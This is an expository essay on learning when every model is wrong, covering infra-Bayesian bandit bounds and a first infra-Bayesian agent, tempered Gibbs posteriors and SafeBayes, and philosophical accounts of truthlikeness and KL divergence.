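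The farmer counts $5,000 that she will never receive because the guarantee applies to the plan as a whole. Someone who switches to the job in dry years has a guarantee of $2,000 over all years, not $3,000. The mathematics shows how an agent that cares about this can update step by step and still follow its original plan. It doesn't show that the farmer ought to care once she knows the year is dry. The update also depends on the agent's goals, because the offset is an amount of reward. Two infra-Bayesians with different goals may therefore have to record different things after the same observation, whereas two Bayesians with different goals can share all their beliefs.

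### What learners can achieve

In robust bandits where the credal sets depend on the unknown hypothesis through linear equations, Kosoy proved that a learner's regret can grow as slowly as the square root of the number of rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. This result covers the traffic lights, even though they have infinitely many possible settings. Kosoy's bound also grew with the square of the number of dimensions needed to describe the hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy later made it proportional to the number of dimensions, so ten dimensions multiply the bound by 10 instead of 100.

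They also proved a bound for tasks that have several steps and a finite list of states. With $S$ states, $A$ actions, $H$ steps per episode and $T$ episodes, regret grows at most in proportion to

$$H\sqrt{S^3 A\,T}$$

again apart from logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew with $T^{2/3}$. For a million episodes $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000 and $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000, although the new bound grows faster with the number of states. Every episode starts afresh, so the learner can always recover from its mistakes.

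The learner forecasts by running a prediction market, as in logical induction. Each partial hypothesis has a bettor that makes money if the hypothesis is true and the market's forecasts conflict with it. The market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. No bettor can then keep winning forever, so the forecasts must come to agree with any true hypothesis.

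But a forecast can agree with the true hypothesis and still be too high. Suppose the true hypothesis is that an arm pays at least 70 cents on average, the arm actually pays 80, and the market keeps forecasting 90. The learner may keep choosing the arm because of that forecast. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, which makes money whenever the market overestimates the reward.

Their algorithms aren't computationally efficient, which is a serious drawback if the aim is to help agents that are smaller than their world. Kosoy and Pathak found a case that a learner can handle in polynomial time. In that case, the set of arms and the set of outcomes are each a ball (a solid sphere in any number of dimensions), and linear equations determine which average outcomes are possible for each arm.

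The learner keeps a region of average outcomes that it considers possible, and picks the arm whose worst outcome within the region is best. The region starts small, so its worst cases are too optimistic at first. If an arm's results fall inside the region, the arm's reward is about what the learner expected, and regret is low. If they fall outside, the learner enlarges the region to include them. Each enlargement multiplies the region's volume by at least a constant factor, so the number of enlargements is only about the logarithm of the number of rounds. The learner never has to learn about outcomes that the adversary doesn't use.

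In the first version, the learner played each arm for a fixed number of rounds before checking the results, and regret grew as $T^{2/3}$. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, given Kosoy and Pathak's notes, reduced this to $\sqrt{T}$ with a learner that moves on as soon as the results look bad enough. No method can improve on $\sqrt{T}$ by more than logarithmic factors, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case with the same limit.

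Small changes make the problem NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. One such change is to let the outcomes form a simplex, the general version of a triangle, instead of a ball. Simplexes are common, because the probability distributions over any finite list of outcomes form one. Another change is to give the set of arms many flat faces. The problem is then hard even for an agent that knows the true hypothesis, because finding the arm with the best guarantee is itself hard. In another example, finding that arm is easy for an agent that knows the hypothesis, but learning the hypothesis is hard. Partial hypotheses reduce what an agent has to know about its world, but they don't necessarily make the remaining calculations easy.

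### The first working agent

Aryal and colleagues built the first infra-Bayesian agent in May 2026. It handles only stateless problems, in which the agent's actions don't affect the choices it faces later. A credal set usually contains infinitely many distributions, but the worst case always lies at one of the set's corners, so the agent stores only the corners. In each round it compares a list of candidate policies, follows the one with the best worst case, and updates.

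When the agent's credal set contained a single distribution, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian in four simple bandit problems, as expected from the theory. A second test used the two arms with chances of 30–70% and 40–80%. The agent always picked the second arm and so could count on 40 cents a round. The Bayesian agents in the comparison were certain of particular chances, and some picked the first arm, which might pay only 30 cents. This comparison is weak because a Bayesian who considered all the allowed chances equally likely would also have picked the second arm, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge.

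The third test was a version of Newcomb's problem. The agent can take just a closed box, or both that box and an open box containing $1. A predictor put $10 in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. If the predictor is right with probability $\alpha$, taking one box earns $10\alpha$ on average and taking both earns $1 + 10(1-\alpha)$. The two are equal when $\alpha$ is 0.55. The agent took both boxes below that accuracy and one box above it, as it should have.

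But Aryal and colleagues had given the agent the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and a formula for how the prediction depends on the agent's policy, so it had nothing to learn. Any agent that used the same formula to compare policies would have done as well.

On AXRP, Kosoy described a more ambitious approach, in which the hypothesis leaves the prediction open and assigns infinite reward to any case where the prediction is false. A false prediction can then never be the worst case, so the agent plans as if the predictor will be right and takes one box. The method fails in some versions of the problem where the outcome depends on what the agent would do in a situation that never arises.

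In the last and most informative test, one arm pays $1 with 70% probability and the other with 30%, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a "risky" world, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of costing $1,000. The agent can recover from this loss, so the arm isn't a trap in the strict sense. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm pays better, but none over whether its world is risky.

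| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who assumes 99% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who assumes 1% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian who assumes 1% | 0.4 |

In mostly risky worlds, the agent therefore did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior, and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, its caution greatly reduced its earnings, because it spent nearly every round on the arm that paid 30 cents instead of the one that paid 70.

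The chance of losing $1,000 seems to have been about 1% per pull, judging from the regrets. At that rate, avoiding the better-paying arm is worthwhile only if the chance of a risky world is above about 4%. The infra-Bayesian agent avoids that arm however likely a risky world is. That is sensible for someone who has no idea whether the chance of a risky world is 1% or 99%, but a mistake for someone with good evidence that it's 1%.

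### What the agent still has to assume

Infra-Bayesianism still requires a form of realizability, since its guarantees hold only if at least one of the partial hypotheses is true, but this requirement is much easier to meet. For the earlier coin that lands heads 60% of the time, "between 55% and 65%" would have been a true hypothesis, and so would "anything can happen". The second guarantees nothing useful, so it also matters how much the agent's true hypotheses guarantee.

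A useful partial hypothesis can still be false, and the agent may not find out in time. A single exception refutes the hypothesis that every odd bit is zero. The hypothesis that someone always keeps their promises can fit a thousand rounds of evidence perfectly and then fail in the next round. Most regularities that people rely on have exceptions, so a careful designer would have to allow for some, which would weaken the guarantee.

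There is also a partial answer to the complaint that an agent that plans for the worst would be too cautious to do anything, since a meteor could always strike. If the agent gives 10% of its weight to a hypothesis under which anything can happen, the worst case under that hypothesis is equally bad whatever the agent does. It therefore lowers the value of every action by the same amount, and the agent's choice depends only on the hypotheses that hold the other 90% of the weight.

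Appel and Kosoy also point out that a learner with low regret on every hypothesis in its class must do about as well as the most favorable true hypothesis guarantees. In the example where the two arms paid 70 and 40 cents, suppose the class also included the hypothesis that the first arm pays at least 65 cents on average in every round. The learner would then have to average about 65 cents in the long run, so it couldn't stay with the second arm.

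This answer doesn't help in the experiment with risky worlds, where the agent was cautious because its designers gave it no probability for the risk. Had they put the safe and the risky worlds in separate hypotheses with weights of 99% and 1%, it would have behaved like the Bayesian. Infra-Bayesianism lets designers leave out a probability but has no rule for when they should. Part of the old problem of choosing a prior therefore remains, because designers must still decide which questions should have one.

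People also have to supply the partial hypotheses. In Kosoy's examples, they come from experts. Traffic engineers might use simulations to find which features of driving are stable. In another example, medical studies show how two of a patient's three symptoms respond to drugs, and the doctor makes no forecast about the third. Appel and Kosoy describe a household robot that can have fixed probabilities for how objects move but only a set of possibilities for what people will do. Someone has to decide which things get fixed probabilities, and a robot that expected the worst from people in every respect would probably not be very useful.

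The bound for tasks with finitely many states needs less expert knowledge because the class includes every partial hypothesis about those states and actions, subject to a limit on the total reward. The proof replaces each hypothesis with a simpler one that recommends an action in each state and claims only that the reward for that action plus a score for the next state will average at least a certain amount. These simpler hypotheses resemble those in Oesterheld and colleagues' auction, which recommend an option and promise a reward, but their score also accounts for later steps.

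A robot whose situation depends on 30 yes-or-no facts has over a billion states, and the regret bound grows faster than the number of states. To learn in a reasonable time, the robot would need hypotheses that treat many states alike, and somebody would have to know which states those are. Kosoy suggested on AXRP that a logical language for building hypotheses might make them easier to specify and learn, but in 2021 this was only a hope.

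## Changing the update rule when every model is wrong

Infra-Bayesianism requires people to supply a new kind of hypothesis. Many statisticians would rather keep their existing models, which they know are all false, and change how they use data to shift weight among them.

The usual way to do this is with a Gibbs posterior. Let $\ell_\theta(x)$ be the loss that a model or estimate $\theta$ incurs on an observation $x$, and let $\pi(\theta)$ be its prior weight. After $n$ observations, its new weight is

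$$\pi(\theta \mid x_{1:n}) \;\propto\; \pi(\theta)\,\exp\Big(-\eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_\theta(x_i)\Big)$$

This is the exponential weighting that limits regret in prediction with expert advice, but here the weights represent what the learner has learned about $\theta$. If the loss is log loss in natural logarithms, the exponential factor is the probability of the data under $\theta$, raised to the power $\eta$. Statisticians call this a tempered likelihood. Setting $\eta = 1$ gives Bayes' rule, while with $\eta = 0$ the weights never change. With $\eta = 0.1$, ten observations count for as much as one does under Bayes' rule.

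The update can also use a loss other than log loss. Suppose a hospital wants to estimate its median waiting time and is choosing between 20 and 30 minutes. The median minimizes the average absolute error, so the hospital can use $|\theta - x|$ as the loss. A patient who waits five hours adds 280 to the loss for 20 minutes and 270 to the loss for 30 minutes. At $\eta = 0.1$, this multiplies the odds in favor of 30 minutes by about 2.7. A Bayesian who modeled the waits as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 minutes would multiply those odds by almost a trillion because of this one patient.

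### The argument from coherence

Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, argue that a rational learner must update in this way. They treat the choice of new weights $\nu$ as a decision with two costs, the expected loss on the data and a penalty for moving away from the prior. They also require coherence, which means that updating on two observations one after the other must give the same result as updating on both at once. They prove that the penalty must then be a KL divergence, so the learner should minimize

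$$\int \ell_\theta(x)\,\nu(d\theta) + D(\nu \,\|\, \pi)$$

The solution is the Gibbs posterior, with $\eta$ absorbed into the loss. Many simpler rules aren't coherent. For example, if a rule divides each weight by one plus the loss, two observations with a loss of 1 each would divide the weight by 4 if they arrived separately, but by 3 if they arrived together.

The argument assumes that the losses from separate observations add up, and it does not determine $\eta$, because any multiple of a loss is equally coherent. If the hospital recorded its waits in seconds instead of minutes, every loss would be 60 times as large, which would have the same effect as multiplying $\eta$ by 60. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) notes that a probability model fixes this scale in ordinary Bayesian learning, whereas with a general loss the scale is part of the decision problem. The paper therefore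 distinguishes weights that express beliefs from weights that only serve a decision.

For Bissiri and colleagues, the weight of $\theta$ is a degree of belief that $\theta$ has the lowest expected loss, not that $\theta$ is true. This interpretation makes sense even if every model is false, as long as one of them is best. If the coin is fair and the only hypotheses are that the probability of heads is 0.6 or 0.4, neither is best because both have the same expected loss.

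### A good model that Bayes' rule misses

Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, showed that Bayes' rule can go wrong for a long time even when the class contains a good model. They simulated an outcome that depends on four of 50 variables and random noise. For each data point they also tossed a coin, and on heads they set the outcome and all the variables to exactly zero.

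The learner used standard linear models, which wrongly assumed that the noise was equally large everywhere. One of the models still had the right four variables with the right coefficients, so it predicted the average outcome as well as possible. The prior favored simple models like this one, but Bayes' rule moved the weight to models with many more variables. Until the learner had seen about 100 data points, its squared error was about three times the lowest achievable, and it overestimated its own accuracy. The same learner did very well in a second experiment, where the noise was equally large everywhere.

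The trouble arises because a model with 50 variables is itself a mixture of many possible sets of coefficients, and it gains weight when the mixture forecasts well by log loss. At the zero points, all these sets predict nearly the same outcome, so the mixture's forecast is narrow and scores very well. Elsewhere they disagree, and the forecast is wide. The mixture can therefore match noise that varies from place to place, which no single set of coefficients can do, but its average prediction away from zero is poor.

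By log loss, the mixture was better than the best single model. After about 90 data points, its lead was so large that a Bayesian who trusted the models and the prior would have given such a lead a probability below $e^{-30}$, or about one in 10 trillion. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. The learner did better than any regret bound requires, but it was a poor choice for someone who needed low squared error.

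Bayes' rule recovered with more data, but took much longer with 100 variables than with 50. This suggests that it would never recover with an unlimited number of variables, though Grünwald and van Ommen didn't prove this. Theorems like Kleijn and van der Vaart's, which show that the weight gathers near the closest model, require conditions that can fail in such large classes.

### Choosing the learning rate with SafeBayes

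Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is SafeBayes, an algorithm that tempers the likelihood and picks $\eta$ from the data. In their experiments it tried 25 values between 1 and 1/256. For each value, it goes through the data in order and adds up the log loss to expect from a single model drawn at random from the current weights:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x_{1:i-1},\,\eta)}\big[-\log f_\theta(x_i)\big]$$

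Here $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the probability, or probability density, that the model gives to the observation. SafeBayes then uses the $\eta$ with the smallest total. Because this score averages the models' losses instead of their forecasts, bad models don't score well just because their mixture forecasts well. On a fair coin, for example, an equal mixture of two models that give heads probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 loses 1 bit per flip, but a model drawn at random from that mixture loses 1.03 bits on average.

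With the learning rate chosen this way, the learner needed only about twice as many data points to reach a given accuracy as in the experiment with correct models. That is close to the best possible, since half of the points carried almost no information. When the models were correct, SafeBayes did only slightly worse than Bayes' rule. The problem persisted on a smaller scale when the easy points were moved away from zero and given a little noise.

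Grünwald and van Ommen also explain why a small $\eta$ helps. Let $\tilde\theta$ be the best model in the class. For each model $\theta$, take the true probability of every outcome and multiply it by

$$\left(\frac{f_\theta(x)}{f_{\tilde\theta}(x)}\right)^{\eta}$$

If the results add up to at most 1 for every $\theta$, we can treat them as probabilities, and they form a new set of hypotheses. The factor is always 1 for $\tilde\theta$, so the new set contains the truth. Applying Bayes' rule to the new hypotheses gives the same weights as applying the tempered update to the old ones. The usual convergence results for correct models therefore apply, although convergence is slower by a factor of about $1/\eta$.

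### The fair coin at a slower rate

Tempering also makes the learner less confident when it predicts a fair coin using only the hypotheses that the probability of heads is 0.6 or 0.4. After $H$ heads and $T$ tails, its odds in favor of 0.6 are $1.5^{\,\eta(H-T)}$. When heads are 10 ahead, setting $\eta = 0.1$ lowers the odds from 58:1 to 1.5:1 and the forecast probability of heads from about 0.6 to 0.52.

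But the typical lead grows with the square root of the number of flips. The tempered learner reaches odds of 58 to 1 once heads are 100 ahead, which takes about 100 times as many flips as a lead of 10. A fixed $\eta$ therefore only delays the swings. It also weakens the regret guarantee, since the learner's maximum regret against the better hypothesis rises from 1 bit to 10.

The condition on $\eta$ shows what is special about this coin. If the coin lands heads 51% of the time, 0.6 is the better hypothesis, and the condition for the other one is

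$$0.51 \times 1.5^{-\eta} + 0.49 \times 1.5^{\,\eta} \;\leq\; 1$$

This holds for any $\eta$ up to about 0.099. If the coin is exactly fair, the sum is greater than 1 for every positive $\eta$, so no fixed rate is small enough.

A rate that keeps falling can work. If the learner sets $\eta = 1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ flips, its odds typically stay below 1.5 to 1 and its forecast stays within about two percentage points of 50%, however many flips it sees. But it learns slowly when one of the hypotheses is right. On a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, Bayes' rule typically reaches odds of 3,300 to 1 after 100 flips, while the slower learner needs 10,000 flips to reach the same odds. Grünwald and van Ommen note in their paper's supplementary material that guarantees against an adversary often require rates this small, and they present SafeBayes as a way to find a larger rate when the data allow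 it.

SafeBayes would not help with the fair coin, however. A hypothesis drawn at random loses 1.03 bits per flip on average whatever the weights are, so the score does not systematically favor any $\eta$. Scoring the mixture's own forecasts would favor a small $\eta$, because a forecast of 50% loses only 1 bit. But in the regression, scoring the mixture selects an $\eta$ close to 1, where hypercompression does the most damage.

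One could also choose the weights to make the mixture predict well. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025) takes this approach and proves that, with enough data, the resulting forecasts are at most slightly worse than those of the best single model. For the fair coin, the ideal weights would be equal, and the forecast would be exactly right.

### Other ways to choose the rate

Statisticians who want something other than good predictions choose $\eta$ differently. Bissiri and colleagues suggest setting it according to how many observations the prior is worth, or so that the Gibbs posterior's intervals match standard confidence intervals. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (Onizuka, 2026) gives a formula for the second approach, matching the spread of the Gibbs posterior to the spread the estimates should have when the model is false. In numerical examples, this tended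 to reduce undercoverage, where intervals contain the right value less often than they should.

*Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks* (Zafar and Nicholls, 2024) proposes simulating data from the fitted model and choosing $\eta$ by how unusual the real data look in comparison. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that this can fail even in a standard linear model with known noise, where the result of the check is the same for every $\eta$. With unknown noise and a common choice of prior, the result doesn't depend on the data, so neither does the chosen $\eta$.

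The natural Bayesian way to choose $\eta$ is to treat it as another unknown and learn it by Bayes' rule. Grünwald and van Ommen tried this in a version of their regression, but it didn't slow the learning nearly enough, because Bayes' rule evaluates $\eta$ by the log loss of the mixture, the same score that caused the original problem.

### When data are plentiful

The choice of learning rate may soon stop mattering for prediction as data accumulate. In *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,000 datasets from a bell curve and tried learning rates from 0.01 to 100. With even a moderate amount of data, a wide range of rates gave almost equally accurate forecasts. They prove that this happens whenever the weight concentrates around the best model in the class, whether or not that model is true. Cross-validation, which chooses the rate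 that best predicts held-out data, then has almost no basis for preferring one rate to another. The rate can still matter in small samples, and in their experiment with a two-outcome process like a coin, it affected some forecasts even after 100 observations.

For example, the coin that lands heads 51% of the time typically gives about 200 more heads than tails in 10,000 flips. Even with $\eta = 0.1$, the odds in favor of 0.6 are then about 3,300 to 1, so the tempered learner ends up with the same wrong forecast as Bayes' rule. McLatchie and colleagues conclude that tempering can't repair poor calibration that comes from a false model.

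More recent work reaches the same conclusion for large samples. The June 2026 result on predictive checks describes a similar effect at every sample size, but only in one narrow family of models. *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (Ray, Avella Medina and Rush, 2026) gives conditions under which a tempered posterior keeps its standard large-sample properties even if the statistician uses the same data to choose the rate.

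These results are compatible with Grünwald and van Ommen's because their regression went wrong before the weight had concentrated on a good model. How much data counts as plentiful therefore depends on the size of the class. An embedded agent with many hypotheses and little experience of its current situation could spend much of its life before that concentration happens, when the learning rate still matters. If its best hypotheses are tied, as with the fair coin, the weight never concentrates and the theorem doesn't apply.

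### What an embedded agent gains

Changing the update rule appeals to an embedded agent mainly because the agent can learn about what matters to it without modeling everything else. The hospital can estimate its median wait without knowing why a few patients wait five hours. If SafeBayes selects an $\eta$ far below 1, that is also a useful warning that the models may be wrong in a way that affects predictions. SafeBayes can't detect every false model, and trying 25 learning rates takes roughly 25 times as much computation as using one.

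The guarantee for SafeBayes is still relative to the class of models. Its main theorem assumes that observations are independent draws from one distribution and that no two models give too extremely different probabilities to the same outcome. Under these assumptions, the weights, averaged over time, concentrate around the best model in the class, even if that model is poor.

The agent also has to know which loss matters. A hospital may need the median wait to tell patients what to expect, but it needs the mean to plan staffing, and a few very long waits can make the mean much larger than the median. Grünwald and van Ommen know of no way to build one Gibbs posterior that is sure to find the best predictor for both purposes. The hospital can compute two posteriors, but an agent that discovers a new purpose later would have to return to its old data, which it may not have had room to keep.

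## Whether a false model can be closer to the truth

An agent that chooses its loss function to suit one purpose may form beliefs that are of little use for the next. It could instead keep aiming at truth, which helps with almost any purpose, and accept beliefs that are only close to true. For example, the solar system has eight planets, so someone who believes it has nine is wrong, but closer to the truth than someone who believes it has nine billion.

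Philosophers call this kind of closeness truthlikeness, or verisimilitude. Karl Popper made the first serious attempt to define it, in the early 1960s. He thought that science makes progress, even though our best theories would probably turn out to be false. If progress means getting nearer to the truth, some false theories must be nearer to it than others.

### Popper's definition and its refutation

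Popper compared theories by what follows from them. A theory's truth content is the set of its true consequences, and its falsity content is the set of its false ones. One theory is closer to the truth than another if it has all the other's true consequences and some more, without any new false ones. It is also closer if it drops some of the other's false consequences without losing any true ones.

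In 1974, Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that replacing one false theory with another can't add true consequences without adding false ones, or remove false consequences without removing true ones. Oddie and Cevolani (2022) set out the proof in *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails*. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. Theory A is that it is cold, rainy and windy, and theory B is that it is cold, dry and still. A seems closer to the truth, and it correctly implies that it is rainy, which B doesn't. But A also implies that it is cold, so it implies "it is cold and rainy", which is false and doesn't follow from B.

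A avoids B's false claim that it is dry, but it also misses a truth that B implies. Because B implies that it is dry, B also implies "if it is cold, it is dry", which A doesn't. This conditional is true because it isn't cold, and logicians count a conditional as true whenever its first part is false.

The same steps work for any two false theories. Let $f$ be a falsehood that A implies. If A implies a truth $a$ that B doesn't, then "$a$ and $f$" is a falsehood that follows from A but not from B. If B implies a falsehood $g$ that A doesn't, then "if $f$ then $g$" is a truth that follows from B but not from A, because A implies $f$ and would then imply $g$ too. So on Popper's definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than another.

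The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001, revised 2022) explains why comparing truth contents alone, as Popper was tempted to do, also fails. "There are nine planets, all made of green cheese" has every true consequence of "there are nine planets" and some more, so it would count as closer to the truth. By this standard, anyone who knew that a theory was false could improve it by adding almost any claim to it.

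### Counting mistakes

Tichý proposed comparing possible states of the world instead. Three yes-or-no features give eight possible states of the weather, and the distance between two states is the number of features on which they differ. If the weather is in fact hot, rainy and windy, then "cold, rainy and windy" is one step from the truth, "cold, dry and windy" is two steps away, and "cold, dry and still" is three. Graham Oddie and Ilkka Niiniluoto later developed this similarity approach at length.

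A less specific claim covers several states, so the approach also needs a rule for combining their distances. One rule takes the average. "It is either rainy or dry" covers all eight states and has an average distance of 1.5, while "hot, rainy and still" has a distance of 1. A false but informative claim can therefore be closer to the truth than an empty true one, which seems right. But "hot or dry" also averages 1.5, while "hot, dry or windy" averages 1.43, so the rule places the second claim closer to the truth even though both are true and the second is vaguer.

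Niiniluoto's rule averages the smallest distance with the sum of all the distances. It never ranks a vaguer truth above a more precise one, but it puts "cold, dry and still" closer to the truth than "cold and dry", even though "still" is false. Philosophers haven't agreed on a rule, and new proposals still appear, such as the account of degrees of truth in *A Theory of Partial Truth for Scientific Statements* (2026).

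On any of these measures, learning a truth can make a false belief worse. Suppose someone is sure there are either 7 planets or 100, and then learns, correctly, that there are more than 7. They now believe there are 100.

How could an agent estimate its distance from a truth it doesn't know? Niiniluoto's answer is to average over the possibilities. If $C_1, C_2, \ldots$ are the possible complete truths and $TL(A \mid C_i)$ is how truthlike $A$ would be if $C_i$ were the case, the expected truthlikeness of $A$ on evidence $e$ is

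$$\sum_i TL(A \mid C_i)\,P(C_i \mid e)$$

This works for tomorrow's weather, where we can list all eight states. It helps an embedded agent much less, because the agent usually can't include the complete truth about its world in such a list.

### Miller's objection

Miller also found a problem with counting mistakes. Suppose weather is called "minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. People could describe all eight states by saying whether the weather is hot, minnesotan and arizonan. The true state, which is hot, rainy and windy, would be described as hot, minnesotan and arizonan.

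| Forecast | Mistakes about hot, rainy, windy | Mistakes about hot, minnesotan, arizonan |
|---|---|---|
| Cold, rainy, windy | 1 | 3 |
| Cold, dry, windy | 2 | 2 |
| Cold, dry, still | 3 | 1 |

The new vocabulary reverses the ranking. Someone who grew up with the new words could call our word "rainy" an artificial compound, just as we might call "minnesotan" one, because "rainy" means "hot if and only if minnesotan".

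One reply is that some features are more basic than others, whatever words people use. The philosopher David Armstrong thought that we would learn which from developed science. Until we do, it is hard to estimate truthlikeness, because we don't know which mistakes to count. But we may have some evidence already. If rain has causes and effects and minnesotan weather as such doesn't, that is a reason to count mistakes about rain. A learner that forms its own categories would need this kind of evidence to tell whether they were more like "rainy" or "minnesotan".

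Tichý replied that the two vocabularies don't describe the same possibilities. "Hot, rainy and windy" and "cold, rainy and windy" differ in only one feature, but their supposed translations into the other vocabulary differ in all three. If a possibility's place among the others is part of what it is, the translations must be wrong. This removes the contradiction but has a serious drawback. Two groups of forecasters could see the same sky and make what look like the same forecasts, yet one group would be close to the truth and the other far from it.

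### What a probability for a false model means

Bayesians have a related difficulty, because a model's weight is supposed to be the probability that it is true. The laws of probability therefore require a weight of zero for any model known to be false, and no later evidence can raise it. But scientists routinely give positive weight to models they know are false, as Vassend (2018) points out in *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference*. For example, meteorologists relate a storm's maximum wind speed to its minimum air pressure with a simple formula that rests on physically impossible assumptions, and linguists fit family trees in which languages split instantly and stay separate forever.

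One repair is to treat the weight as the probability that the model is the best one available, much as Bissiri and colleagues do. Vassend objects that Bayes' rule needs hypotheses that give the data a probability. Unlike "the coin lands heads 30% of the time," the hypothesis "30% is the best available figure" doesn't do this, because it leaves open how the coin behaves. The objection is stronger against ordinary Bayesians than against Bissiri and colleagues, whose update can use losses in place of probabilities.

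Vassend's own solution is to keep the original hypotheses and change what their probabilities mean. A model's probability becomes the probability that it is the closest to the truth of those under consideration, by some chosen measure $v$. An agent can know that all its models are false and still be sure that one of them is closest, so the probabilities can add up to 1.

The right measure of closeness to the truth depends on what the model is for. Suppose an engineer designing a building to withstand storms uses a straight line to predict wind speed from air pressure, although the true relationship is a curve. The largest error matters most, so the best line is the one whose greatest distance from the curve is smallest. If the engineer knows that the curve is fairly flat, very steep lines should start with zero probability of being the best. If closeness instead meant the smallest distance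 from the curve, any line that crossed the curve would be perfect, and steep lines would deserve more weight because they are more likely to cross it.

Vassend concludes that rational probabilities depend partly on goals. Ordinary decision theory separates probabilities from goals, so an agent can change its goals without changing its beliefs. If Vassend is right, an agent that aims at closeness to the truth still has to know its purpose in advance.

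Bayes' rule may also favor a model that is not the closest to the truth by the chosen measure. By Berk's theorem and its successors, the weight tends to concentrate on the model with the smallest KL divergence, whatever $v$ is. Suppose the engineer's true curve is $y = x^2$, with $x$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. The line $y = x - 1/8$ is never off by more than 1/8. But a Bayesian who assumes bell-curve noise of constant size will settle on the line with the smallest average squared error, $y = x - 1/6$, which is off by as much as 1/6. Vassend accepts that the new interpretation may sometimes justify a different update rule.

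Jan Sprenger instead interprets the weight as the probability that a model would be true if one of the models under consideration were. Philosophers usually evaluate such a supposition by considering the possible worlds most like our own, so his interpretation also requires a measure of similarity. Vassend argues that the two interpretations are equivalent, because any ranking of models by closeness yields a ranking of worlds and vice versa. Niiniluoto (2021) replies that this is basically right but that the technical details need correction.

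### Checking models instead of believing them

Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, deny that the weights express belief. Most statisticians think their models are false, so their prior degree of belief in the whole class is 0, not 1. Gelman and Shalizi use the prior to stop estimates from following every accident in the data. They detect that a model is wrong by using predictive checks, which compare simulated data with the real data.

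In Gelman's research on American voters, for example, the first model assumed that income had the same effect on voting in every state. Graphs showed that it didn't fit, so the researchers let the effect vary between states and found that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never calculated the probability that either model was true. When two models compete, Gelman and Shalizi would rather build a larger model that includes both than give one a weight of 40% and the other 60%.

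This approach doesn't need a measure of overall closeness, because it relies on a statistician to look for errors that would affect the question at hand. Gelman and Shalizi compare the Bayesian learner to an employee whose employer can't fully supervise them. The learner is certain that one of its models is exactly right, and the scientist, who knows better, checks its work. An embedded agent would have to do both jobs with the same limited computing power. It would also have to think of a better model whenever its current one failed a check, which Bayes' rule can't help it do.

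### KL divergence as a measure of closeness

KL divergence is a natural candidate for measuring closeness when models assign probabilities. It passes Miller's test because it is a sum over possible outcomes, and renaming the outcomes doesn't change any of the terms. If the weather is certain to be hot, rainy and windy, a forecaster who gives that state a probability of 1/2 has a divergence of 1 bit, and one who gives it 1/4 has a divergence of 2 bits. These figures stay the same if both forecasters call the state "hot, minnesotan and arizonan" instead.

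An agent can also use it to compare models without knowing the truth. If $P$ is the true distribution and $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are two models,

$$D(P \,\|\, Q_1) - D(P \,\|\, Q_2) = \mathbb{E}_P\left[\log_2 \frac{Q_2(x)}{Q_1(x)}\right]$$

The right-hand side is the expected difference in log loss, which the agent can estimate from the two models' past forecasts if the data keep coming from the same distribution. It can't estimate either divergence separately in this way. For example, a forecaster who always says 50% has the same loss on strictly alternating flips as on flips of a fair coin, though the forecast is right only for the fair coin. Vassend (2016), in *Bayesian Statistical Inference and Approximate Truth*, likewise argues that Bayesians can make sense of one model being closer to the truth than another, but have trouble with the idea of a model being approximately true in absolute terms.

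However, KL divergence passes Miller's test only because it ignores how similar outcomes are. Suppose two forecasters both give the true weather a probability of 1/2. One gives the remaining 1/2 to "cold, rainy and windy" and the other gives it to "cold, dry and still". Both have a divergence of 1 bit, so neither gets credit for putting the remaining probability on weather more like the true weather.

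Oddie has argued that this conflict is hard to avoid. Log loss is a proper score, so people never expect a better score from reporting probabilities other than their own. Given fairly weak assumptions, Oddie argues, no proper score can also satisfy the principle of proximity, under which beliefs earn credit for being near the truth. The argument has critics, but an agent that wants both honest probabilities and credit for near misses may have to treat them as separate aims.

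Fatollahi (2023), in *Akaike and the No Miracle Argument for Scientific Realism*, defends KL divergence as the kind of truthlikeness that explains why scientific theories predict so well. A low divergence would explain this because a theory that has it predicts almost as well as the truth. Such a theory could still be wrong about what produces the observations.

### Models with the wrong causes

Suppose it rains on half of all days. The lawn is wet on 90% of rainy days and, because of dew, on 10% of days without rain. In a backward model, the lawn is wet on half of all days and wet lawns cause rain, with a 90% chance of rain when the lawn is wet and a 10% chance when it is dry. Each combination of rain or no rain with a wet or dry lawn has the same probability under this model as in reality, so the model has a KL divergence of zero from the true distribution.

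*Causal KL* (O'Donnell, Korb and Allison, 2021) uses a similar example to show that KL divergence can't distinguish between models that make the same predictions but disagree about causes. It also recalls the dispute about smoking, in which the statistician Ronald Fisher pointed out in 1957 that smoking and lung cancer would go together even if smoking were harmless, provided some gene caused both. Someone who observed only who smoked and who had cancer couldn't tell the two explanations apart.

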